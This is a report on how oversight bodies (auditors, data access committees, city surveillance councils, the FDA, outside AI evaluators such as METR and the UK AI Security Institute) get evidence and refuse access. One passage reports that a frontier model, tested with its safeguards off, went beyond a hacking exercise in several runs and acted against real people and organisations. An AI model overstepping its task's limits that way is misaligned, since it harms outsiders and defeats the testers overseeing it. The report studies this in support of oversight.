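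Fixed terms protect members from whoever appointed them. A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the minister, so a single long term is safer than two short ones. Staggering the terms also helps, because if five members serve five years each and one leaves every year, a new government needs three years to choose a majority. This works only if the government cannot dismiss members before their terms end, and members of American federal agencies have largely lost that protection.

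Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to write because many of the people who understand AI systems have worked for the companies that build them. Members can declare their shareholdings, stay out of cases that involve former employers and agree to wait a year or two before joining a developer. The accounting board went further by making its members full-time and cutting their ties to firms, which costs more but leaves fewer conflicts to manage. Gujarat used engineering colleges for its re-checks. They were experienced auditors but were licensed for a different class of plant, so they never competed for the business of the plants they were checking.

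Checking the checkers can add little to the total cost, even if every judge needs another judge, as an old objection holds. If auditors check plants and colleges check auditors, somebody should presumably check the colleges, and so on without end. But if each layer re-checks a random 20% of the work of the layer below, and each check costs as much as the original, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, which never exceeds 1.25 times the cost of the first layer.

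Collusion is a bigger problem than cost, because extra layers add nothing if they all depend on the same people. Duflo and colleagues concede that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. It is therefore better for the checkers to have different funders and different interests. They can also check one another, without anyone at the top. For example, a court can overrule the forum, while newspapers and patients' groups read the decisions that both publish. A higher body also doesn't need to be able to do the forum's job. The regulators who oversee the accounting board can veto its appointments but cannot rewrite its standards, so a company would gain much less by capturing them than by capturing the board.

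Checks on auditors are also easy to leave out. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but by 2019 it had not introduced the on-site re-checks, and officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead. No official told 3ie why, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of the existing auditors, may have been the reason.

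## What can a forum judge when the developer controls the evidence?

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the pollution at the plant themselves. A committee that judges an AI system can rarely do the same, because the developer holds the code, the training data and most of the test results. So while the company that wants chest scans needs the committee's approval, the committee needs the company's evidence to decide whether to give it.

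A committee with something to offer companies can ask for evidence in return. Suppose three companies have tumour detectors that miss 5%, 10% and 20% of tumours, and all three would rather not disclose this. If the committee treats a silent company as average, it assumes a miss rate of about 12%. The two better companies then gain by showing their results, which leaves the third as the only silent one, and the committee can infer that its detector is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the committee can check the results and disclosure places little burden on the companies. It also fails if a company has never run the test, because the company can truthfully say that it has no results. The committee must therefore require companies to run the test as well as report the result.

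An examiner who controls nothing the developer wants cannot make this trade and has to work with whatever the developer hands over. Most outside examination of frontier models has worked this way.

### The ASPIRE criteria

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, set out what outside examiners of large language models need. Their six criteria spell ASPIRE:

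- Access: examiners can use the model and the components around it, and can learn how the developer built it.
- Searching attitude: they hunt for unknown problems as well as running standard tests, which a developer can game as Volkswagen gamed emissions tests.
- Proportionality: riskier models get closer examination, with capability, novelty and number of users as rough guides to risk.
- Independence: the developer gives up some control over who the examiners are, what they study, what they see and whom they tell.
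- Resources: examiners have enough time, money and computing power.
- Expertise: the examiners between them understand the relevant fields. For biological weapons, only a few government bodies may have the right people.

None of the six criteria is a power to impose consequences. Independence comes closest, but it only ensures that examiners can report their results. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the findings to inform decisions about whether to train, release or recall a model, but left those decisions to developers and governments. An examination could meet all six criteria and the developer could release the model anyway. This is a limit of the framework, not a mistake in it, because Anderljung and colleagues treated AI governance as partly an information problem and said that information alone was far from sufficient.

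Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever decides what examiners may see can in effect veto the whole examination. The developer usually holds this power, so a frontier developer can turn examiners away. In the NHS design, the committee held it and could refuse the company access.

### What each kind of access can prove

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the whole system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels, and the table applies those levels to the tumour detector. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training sets.

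| Access | What the examiner gets | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit scans and see the answers | The detector missed 6% of tumours in these 2,000 scans | How it handles scans unlike these |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal values, such as probabilities | It was close to guessing on many scans that it got right | Why it was unsure |
| White-box | Has the weights and can retrain the system | A systematic search found tiny changes to a scan that hide a tumour | Whether the company knew |
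| Outside-the-box | Has documents, code, training data and internal test results | Few training scans came from old machines, and the company knew it | Whether the finished detector behaves as the documents describe |

Black-box tests are good at finding common faults but can't easily rule out rare ones. If an examiner runs 3,000 randomly chosen scans and never sees a particular fault, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one scan in 1,000. Hospitals that read a million similar scans a year could still encounter the fault nearly 1,000 times.

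The same arithmetic applies to frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The examiners found the behaviour because it was common. If it had occurred in one run in 1,000, they would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs.

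That test also depended on a concession from the developer. Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the institute's examiners could see what the model would do without them. Casper and colleagues note that a black-box examiner cannot study a model separately from the filters around it, so a dangerous model behind a good filter may look harmless.

White-box access lets an examiner search for failures more efficiently, because seeing how each small change to the input affects the model's calculations allows the examiner to work towards a failure instead of guessing. Retraining the model slightly can also reveal abilities it has but does not normally show. Developers reasonably worry that somebody will steal the weights, but Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the examiner can run any process on the model through an interface and cannot copy it.

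Documents provide different information from tests, such as why the developer thought a system was good enough, but they cannot replace tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

As of early 2024, the publicly known voluntary audits had consisted of black-box testing and a few summary documents. By 2026 some examiners had far more access, including to internal data and interviews with staff, but the companies still set the terms.

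### Mythos 5.1 and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026, with looser safeguards than those on its general models. The UK institute had tested Anthropic's earlier frontier models before release. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit this model to the institute but gave similar American organisations access.

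Anthropic came closest to explaining the decision in its announcement of the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company's statement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and reports that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. That explains why no foreign body had the model, but not who restricted access or whether Anthropic had asked for an exception for safety testers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not connect the decision to the institute's findings about Mythos 5.

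The only evidence of retaliation is that the institute had published those embarrassing findings on 4 August, four weeks before the release. Later events favour a different explanation. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The stated aim, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure first.

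A US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy could also explain the case of Mythos 5.1. The institute's testing of OpenAI's Astra model in early September counts against this explanation, although American testers may already have finished with that model. Anthropic also kept working with the institute, and on 23 October each published its own investigation of the Mythos 5 incident.

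By then the policy had apparently changed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters account of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, that the administration had dropped its request and that American developers could again give models to the institute before release.

Whichever explanation is right, the institute lost the chance to examine a model before release because a company or a foreign government preferred that it didn't. It had expert staff, government backing and a record of finding serious problems, but it controlled nothing that Anthropic needed for the launch. A power to compel testing would have to come from legislation.

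Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. In 2023, shortly after OpenAI had spent six months evaluating GPT-4, Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside examination for frontier models. METR drafted its summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version.

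### METR's redacted assessment

METR worked much more closely with the company in its next project. For more than eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

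METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Both figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and its estimate of the rate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

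Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR says at the start that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was holding back confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

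This is a respectable reason, because a document that explains why one company's research is going faster could help its rivals go faster too, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But the same right would let a company remove evidence merely because it was embarrassing, and an outsider couldn't tell from the gap in the text which reason applied. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

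METR had negotiated some protection. It could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. They can discount the conclusion accordingly, which would be impossible if Anthropic had removed the material without disclosure.

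Anthropic also kept control of the scope. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. So Anthropic gave up paying the examiners but kept the final say over what they studied, saw and published, all of which ASPIRE counts under independence.

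METR still criticised Anthropic's risk reporting. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it inferred too much from a small staff survey. In November, after reading a private version of another report, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An examiner without inside access could hardly have reached that judgement.

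Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's assessment led many to expect faster progress. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A data access committee has less to fear from offending an applicant, because the applicant still needs the data.

One improvement would be to let someone other than the developer rule on redactions. METR could ask for a passage to stay in, Anthropic could explain in private the danger of publishing it, and a public authority or a third party they both trusted could decide. European law already has a procedure much like this for online platforms.

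### When a public authority decides who sees the data

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides which researchers may study a platform's internal data. An AI developer falls under this rule only if one of its products counts as such a platform or search engine.

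Suppose a university team wants to know whether a video platform recommends self-harm videos to teenagers. The team applies to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, often Ireland. It can also apply through its own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to public health, elections or fundamental rights. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

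If the team qualifies, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if handing the data over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

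A platform with the same worry that Anthropic had about METR's report would therefore have to persuade a regulator. The regulator could protect trade secrets without refusing the researchers access, for example by requiring them to work on the data in a secure environment. The researchers must also meet conditions, and the coordinator can end their access if they stop meeting them. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

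The procedure is slow. Coordinators have up to 80 working days to decide whether to send a request. Researchers could not use this route until 29 October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law, because the route needed further rules first.

The first penalty came under a simpler part of Article 40, which requires platforms to let researchers study public data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access to this data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120m for three breaches of the act, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that refusing researchers can cost a platform money, which was not true when the UK institute went without Mythos 5.1. It is weaker evidence about internal data, because researchers can't check that data as easily. They can compare public posts with what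 the platform supplies, but the platform extracts the internal data itself, and a researcher who has never seen the full records may not notice that something is missing.

### Who can understand the evidence?

Even if a forum gets all the documents it asks for, it still has to understand them. For example, auditors failed to report fraud at the American energy company Enron. Anderljung and colleagues say this was partly because the committee overseeing the auditors lacked expertise and resources.

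Data access committees may have a similar weakness. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that they had mostly dealt with privacy, though this doesn't show how many harms they missed. The focus on privacy is easy to explain, because a member can judge privacy largely from the application, by checking who will hold the scans and whether anyone could identify the patients. But somebody has to test a detector to judge whether it will miss more cancers in one group of patients, and a committee of part-time members has nobody to do that.

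The NHS design included one computer scientist or AI specialist among its eleven members. That person could ask good questions in a meeting but could not examine every system the committee reviewed. METR's two and a half people spent about 28 person-weeks on one question about one company. A tumour detector is much simpler. If four person-weeks were enough for each application, a committee with 20 applications a year would need 80 person-weeks, or about two full-time examiners.

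One should be an engineer who can run the prototype, and the other a statistician who can compare its mistakes across hospitals, scanners and groups of patients. The committee could also hire specialists briefly, for example to study whether radiologists become less careful when a detector has not flagged a scan. If each examiner cost £90,000 a year with overheads and the specialists cost £60,000 in total, the bill would be £240,000, or £12,000 an application. That is just over 1% of the £1m that access was worth to the invented company, and a fixed application fee could cover it.

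Hiring the examiners may be harder than paying for them, since developers want the same people. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A health service cannot match a frontier developer's salaries, but it could borrow staff from universities or share examiners with other data access committees.

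Unlike METR, these examiners could also produce evidence that the developer does not control, because the health service holds scans that the company has never seen and the engineer can test the prototype on them. The committee would still need terms of reference that let it act on the result. If its rules allow refusal only on privacy grounds, it would have to approve a detector even if its own staff had found that it missed more tumours in one group of patients.

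## How often do bodies with this power refuse, and what do their decisions change?

A committee with good examiners and full authority to refuse could still approve everything submitted to it. The NHS imaging committee has no known decisions, so the evidence has to come from gatekeepers already operating. American city councils that control police surveillance technology are especially useful examples because they debate and vote in public. They mainly hold to account the police department that uses a system, and only indirectly the company that sells it.

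### How a city approves a surveillance tool

At least 15 American jurisdictions have passed laws for "community control over police surveillance", according to Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*, a law firm's undated summary of a study it released with a New York privacy group. San Diego passed one in August 2022, the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. Wray (2022), in *San Diego’s surveillance tech ordinance receives approval*, describes its steps, which would work like this for cameras that read licence plates:

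1. The police hold community meetings in the areas where the cameras would go.
2. They write an impact report and a use policy, which sets the rules for using the cameras.
3. A Privacy Advisory Board reviews the proposal and advises the council.
4. The city council votes on whether to approve it.
5. The council reviews its approval every year, using a report from the police on how they used the cameras.

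The board is advisory, and the council has the power over access. That power is strongest if the police must stop using any tool the council does not approve. EFF, an American digital rights group, wants every such law to include this rule, narrow exemptions for emergencies, and a right for residents to sue. The model law in the *Surveillance Toolkit* from ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, also requires the council to hold a public hearing before it approves a use policy.

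San Diego soon found that it had given itself too much to review. The ordinance allowed one year to approve existing technologies, but StateScoop reports that city agencies had more than 300, or about six a week. The council extended the deadline to September 2026. In January 2024 it also made substantial changes to the law, despite opposition from privacy advocates. KPBS (2024) reports that Mayor Todd Gloria, who pushed for most of the amendments, considered the law overly broad. He had a point, since a council that has to review 300 tools in a year will not examine many of them well.

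### Oakland approves a contract that nobody signs

Oakland has a similar law and a Privacy Advisory Commission. According to the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for April, when the commission reviews an annual report on a technology, it can find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe, recommend that the police stop using the technology, or propose changes to the use policy.

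The commission's most disputed case involves Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras record the licence plates of passing vehicles in a searchable database. Police departments can share this data, so a camera that one city installed to find stolen cars can help an agency elsewhere find a person. Many opponents in California feared that federal immigration officers would use the data.

In 2025 Oakland's police asked for a two-year, $2.25m contract with Flock. It would cover 290 plate readers and 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and let the police connect privately owned cameras to their network. Local News Matters reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October. In November a council committee split 2–2 after more than three hours of comments and discussion. According to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader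 contract* (2025), more than 100 people had signed up to speak, and the vast majority were opposed.

A different committee sent the proposal straight to the full council, which approved it 7–1 in December. Observers had expected the police to have to bring an amended version back to the first committee. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in November, voted yes after helping write amendments that bar Flock from sharing data with agencies outside California and require five independent audits over the two-year contract.

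Those conditions may have had no effect, because eight months later the city still had not signed the contract. The Oakland Observer, a local news site, confirmed this with the police and discussed it in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). The council only authorises officials to sign, and nobody seems to know why they didn't. The police kept using the readers, perhaps under an older agreement with the California Highway Patrol. The 40 extra cameras never arrived, and the five audits may not have started, since they were tied to the new contract.

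Meanwhile, the existing readers recorded about 638 million plate captures in 2025, or roughly 6,000 per camera per day if 290 cameras ran all year. On 4 June 2026 the commission considered the police's report on that year. According to the draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July, police told the commissioners that they reviewed each data request individually and did not accept bulk requests. The commission voted 5–0 that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil rights were protected.

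At the same meeting, the commission also voted 5–0 to make the same finding on five other annual reports, including those on drones and thermal cameras. The minutes list no discussion of four of them. Four weeks later, the commission's agenda included allegations that two regional intelligence networks had gained unauthorised access to Flock data. The commission had reason to be suspicious before then, because the campaign group Secure Justice had sued the city in November 2025. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that the suit accused Oakland of sharing data improperly and breaking a 2024 settlement. These are allegations, but the commission's favourable finding relied heavily on the police's own account.

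### San Diego says yes, then no

San Diego was arguing about cameras before it had an ordinance. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30m on streetlights with sensors and cameras, mainly to collect data on traffic and parking. PANA, an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras, republished a San Diego Union-Tribune article, *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which says that the police took well over a year to realise that the lights contained cameras. Police began using the cameras to investigate crimes in 2018, residents objected, and the system was shut off in late summer 2020.

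In 2023, with the ordinance in place, the council voted 6–3 to approve new plate readers, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). The city mounted them with 500 streetlight cameras and used Flock's software.

The council then had to rely on police reports to judge how the readers were working. In April 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board complained in its *San Diego Police Department’s 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) that the police measured their tools' performance in limited and inconsistent ways. The police had also left out a period when other Californian agencies could access the plate data. They called the omission a mistake and added the period to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025). In the same document, the department said it had stopped sharing data with federal and out-of-state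 agencies after guidance from California's justice department. This was an improvement, but it seems to have been prompted by the state government rather than the city's review.

San Diego's city council made continued police use of license plate readers depend on the annual review. The police could keep using them only if their report won approval at a series of meetings, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review*, a city page that carried the mayor's message in support of the readers. In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop the police from using the readers until they had changed their report. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) said that both Flock and the police were breaking the ordinance. The board also wanted Flock to attest in writing that it followed the city's policies.

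A week later a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the board, according to 10News. On 9 December the full council approved all 54 of the police department's technologies. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reports that 52 passed unanimously, while the streetlight cameras passed 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3.

The board's advice still had some influence. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the police agreed to accept or consider most of its recommendations, and that the police chief said the department had expanded auditing and tightened its data-sharing rules. "Accept or consider" may overstate the board's influence, because a department can consider a recommendation and do nothing.

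That same month, the police signed a contract for another Flock product, Flock Nova, without taking it through the review, saying it was exempt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the deal public the following April. The police might have been right about the law, but a department that decides for itself which tools need approval can avoid the council's review.

PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), which republishes a report by the local broadcaster KPBS, says that a majority of the council voted in mid-2026 to continue the contract, five months before the council ended it. Three supporters of the readers then changed their minds. Stephen Whitburn changed his in October, after months of public pressure. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert did the same in November, when they learned that the police had used the readers in an internal investigation to track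 an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship.

The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end police use of the readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, but kept dozens of other technologies. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the police had used the readers in six investigations of specific allegations against employees, and said that their policy allowed this. The council did not have to decide whether they were right, because it could stop authorising the technology either way.

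By noon the day after the decision, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. By the end of the week, Flock had disconnected its services. The city was arranging for Flock to erase its data, apart from what police had already saved as evidence. The company that supplied the hardware agreed to remove the cameras at no charge.

San Diego is therefore good evidence that a forum can stop a system that is already running, but weaker evidence that its review process finds the problems. The board had recommended a halt a year earlier and lost. Whitburn and the three members who voted no in 2025 gave opponents only four votes on a council of nine. The tracking scandal raised that to six, enough to override a veto, although the mayor had by then promised not to use one. Public fear of the federal immigration crackdown also mattered. The ordinance gave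 the council a set time to act on these concerns, but it did not obviously make the city act faster. Police used the old streetlight cameras for about two years before the city shut them down, and the Flock readers for about three.

Nobody has yet shown whether San Diego is better off without the readers. The police said the cameras had helped with hundreds of investigations, so withdrawing them may leave some crimes unsolved, and those will be hard to count.

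### Other cities and other vendors

Elsewhere, councils have used every option from refusal to approval with conditions:

- Santa Cruz ended its Flock contract in January 2026 by 6–1, after reports that outside agencies had accessed local data on behalf of federal law enforcement. Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026) notes that it left open the possibility of a replacement.
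- San Jose kept its readers in March but unanimously scaled back the programme. Its police chief had proposed the changes, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).
- Cleveland extended its contract in July, after a committee shortened the extension and limited data sharing outside the city. WYSU (2026) reports that three of the four committee members present had voted no a month earlier.
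- Albany, California, went further in September and turned down a new contract for fewer cameras just before its Flock contract ended, as Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*, reports.

A council can refuse a contract without a surveillance ordinance, so not all of these votes test such laws. The votes also cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate, because a city that leaves Flock is more likely to make the news than one that renews.

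Rejecting one vendor may not change much if the police can hire another. Morano (2026) raises this issue in *Fresno drops Flock. Who will they work with instead?*, after the city joined dozens of cities and counties in leaving Flock. Flock has a strong reason to improve if it is losing customers. But if a new vendor's cameras collect the same data under the same rules, the police department has only had to change its supplier.

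Conditions may not prevent misuse. San Francisco tightened its rules for license plate readers in October 2026, and officials said the new safeguards would prevent misuse. Sturm (2026), in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, points out that similar existing laws had failed to prevent questionable searches. The city's council will have another chance to use its leverage in February 2027, when the contract comes up for renewal (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

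### Stanford withholds the grant

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review uses research funding as leverage. It covers risks to society that research ethics committees usually leave out, such as a finished AI system that treats a minority group badly. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) describe the review's first year in *Ethics and society review*.

Researchers applying to a participating grant programme write a short statement of how their project could affect society and how they would reduce the risks. After the programme chooses projects on their merits, a panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statements and may ask for changes or a conversation. The programme releases the money only after the researchers complete this process.

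In that first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals to an AI grant programme and eventually supported all of them. It asked ten of the 35 smaller projects to do more work on their plans. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, misuse, and whether datasets represented the population.

All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Because few researchers answered, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. They were reporting on themselves to colleagues at their own university, and there was no comparison group. The survey is decent evidence that the review made researchers think about their designs, but it cannot show that the review reduced later harm.

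Stanford's review has an advantage over the city councils' because it comes before work starts, when a research team can easily choose a different dataset. San Diego, by contrast, had to dismantle a network of 500 cameras.

### Research ethics and data access committees

Research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards (IRBs), have been approving and refusing studies for decades. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of these boards, none of which established whether the boards protected the people taking part in research. The studies mostly examined how the boards were organised, how long they took and how consistent they were. Different boards often reached different decisions about the same study.

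The problem remained in 2023, when the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the government examine ways to measure how well the boards protect people. Regulators had mainly checked whether boards followed procedures, but a board can follow procedures and still approve a dangerous trial.

The boards may still be useful, because researchers who know that a board will read their plans may drop dangerous ideas before writing anything down. But the evidence for that benefit is mostly indirect, even after half a century.

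Data access committees refuse more often, at least in genetics. *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions* (Paltoo et al., 2014) reports that the US National Institutes of Health's committees had approved about 70% of roughly 17,700 requests for genetic data by the end of 2013. But these committees mainly check whether a proposed use fits the consent the original participants gave. If participants agreed only to cancer research, the committee should turn down a good diabetes study. Applicants can also correct their forms and try again. The high refusal rate therefore shows that the committees read the applications, but not that 30% of the projects would have caused harm.

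### AI medical devices

The FDA controls access to the American market for AI medical devices as well as for drugs. Its public list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025. Most reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A company can often show this without a new clinical trial, so the requirement is much easier to meet than the one for a new drug. The FDA aims to decide these cases within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

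*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a study of clinical performance, and 24% stated that none had been done. Fewer than a third of those reporting a study gave results by sex, so doctors reading a tumour detector's summary often couldn't tell whether it missed more cancers in women than in men. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but hospitals choosing a device have to rely on what is public.

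Some faults appear soon after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) followed 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

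A recall may only require the company to correct the software, not withdraw it. A low recall rate does not prove that the software is safe, because hospitals may never notice faults that show up only in statistics. The early recalls suggest that the FDA's review lets through some faults that more testing could have caught.

The FDA's list cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate because it contains only the devices that passed. It omits companies that gave up and does not show how many improved their evidence after the FDA asked questions.

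### What does a low refusal rate mean?

The gatekeepers differ too much for a ranking, but most of those with usable figures seldom refuse.

| Gatekeeper | Cases decided | Refused or withdrawn | Conditions or changes | Time | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego council, December 2025 | 54 police technologies | None | Police accepted or agreed to consider most of the board's advice on plate readers | 34 days after that advice | Police said they had expanded auditing |
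| San Diego council, November 2026 | About 54 police technologies | 2 | Not known | Officers lost access to plate readers the next day | Police use of the readers ended |
| Oakland council, December 2025 | 1 Flock contract | None | Five audits and limits on data sharing | About two months after the commission's vote | Contract still unsigned in August 2026 |
| Oakland commission, June 2026 (advice only) | 6 annual reports | None | Asked police to report on the effect of wider data sharing | One meeting | Not known |
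| Stanford review, first year | 41 grant proposals | None | At least 10 projects did more work | Not known | 58% of respondents said it influenced their design |
| NIH data access committees, to 2013 | About 17,700 requests | About 30% not approved | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| FDA, AI devices to November 2024 | 950 authorised | Not known | Not known | 90-day target for most devices | 60 devices later recalled |

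A gatekeeper listed with "None" for refusals may be approving everything without real scrutiny, but effective gatekeepers can have low refusal rates too. Suppose the police in three similar cities each have 100 ideas for using surveillance technology, and 30 of the ideas would do more harm than good.

In one city, the police submit all 100 projects and the council refuses only the two worst. Its refusal rate is 2%, and 28 harmful projects go ahead. In a second city, the police know that the council is strict, so they drop 28 of the harmful projects without applying. The council refuses two of the remaining 72, a rate of just under 3%, and no harmful project goes ahead. In a third city, the police submit all 100, and the council makes them fix 28 of the harmful ones and refuses the other two. Its refusal rate is also 2%, and no harmful project goes ahead. The three refusal rates are almost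 the same, but the first council stopped only two of the 30 harmful projects.

Police sometimes drop surveillance projects before a council formally refuses them, and these cases would not count as refusals. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group Restore the Fourth, says that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew their requests for plate readers and video analysis software when the council pushed back. In neighbouring Cambridge, the prospect of an ordinance reportedly ended a partnership between the police and Amazon's Ring, which sells doorbell cameras. The group thinks that police partly wanted to avoid the trouble of seeking approval, and that trouble could discourage useful projects as well as harmful ones.

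Improvements made during review can be trivial. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026) shows that in April 2026 the city's police agreed to add a statement to their report on a phone-tracing tool, saying that they had found no violations of city policy. This made the report more complete but did not change how anyone used the tool. Oakland's five audits would be a much bigger change if they took place.

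Better data could distinguish between these explanations. Somebody could test whether a forum is a rubber stamp by sending it a few realistic applications with serious flaws and counting how many it catches. A less deceptive method is to send a random sample of real applications to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's decisions. If the second panel would have refused a fifth of what the first approved, the first may be too lenient or the second too strict. Looking at which approved projects later caused harm would help to settle that.

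Deterrence leaves fewer records, so the forum would have to count enquiries, drafts and withdrawn requests as well as completed applications, and ask people why they gave up. Researchers could also compare similar cities before and after some of them adopt an ordinance. If police departments start requesting fewer risky tools in the cities that adopt one but not in the others, the law probably deterred them.

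To measure improvement, a forum could publish the first and final versions of each application and mark the changes it asked for. It would then need to check that applicants carried them out. For plate readers, an auditor could check a random sample of searches each year to see how many had a lawful reason. If 5% were improper before a council tightened the rules and 1% afterwards, the review would have achieved something even without any refusals.

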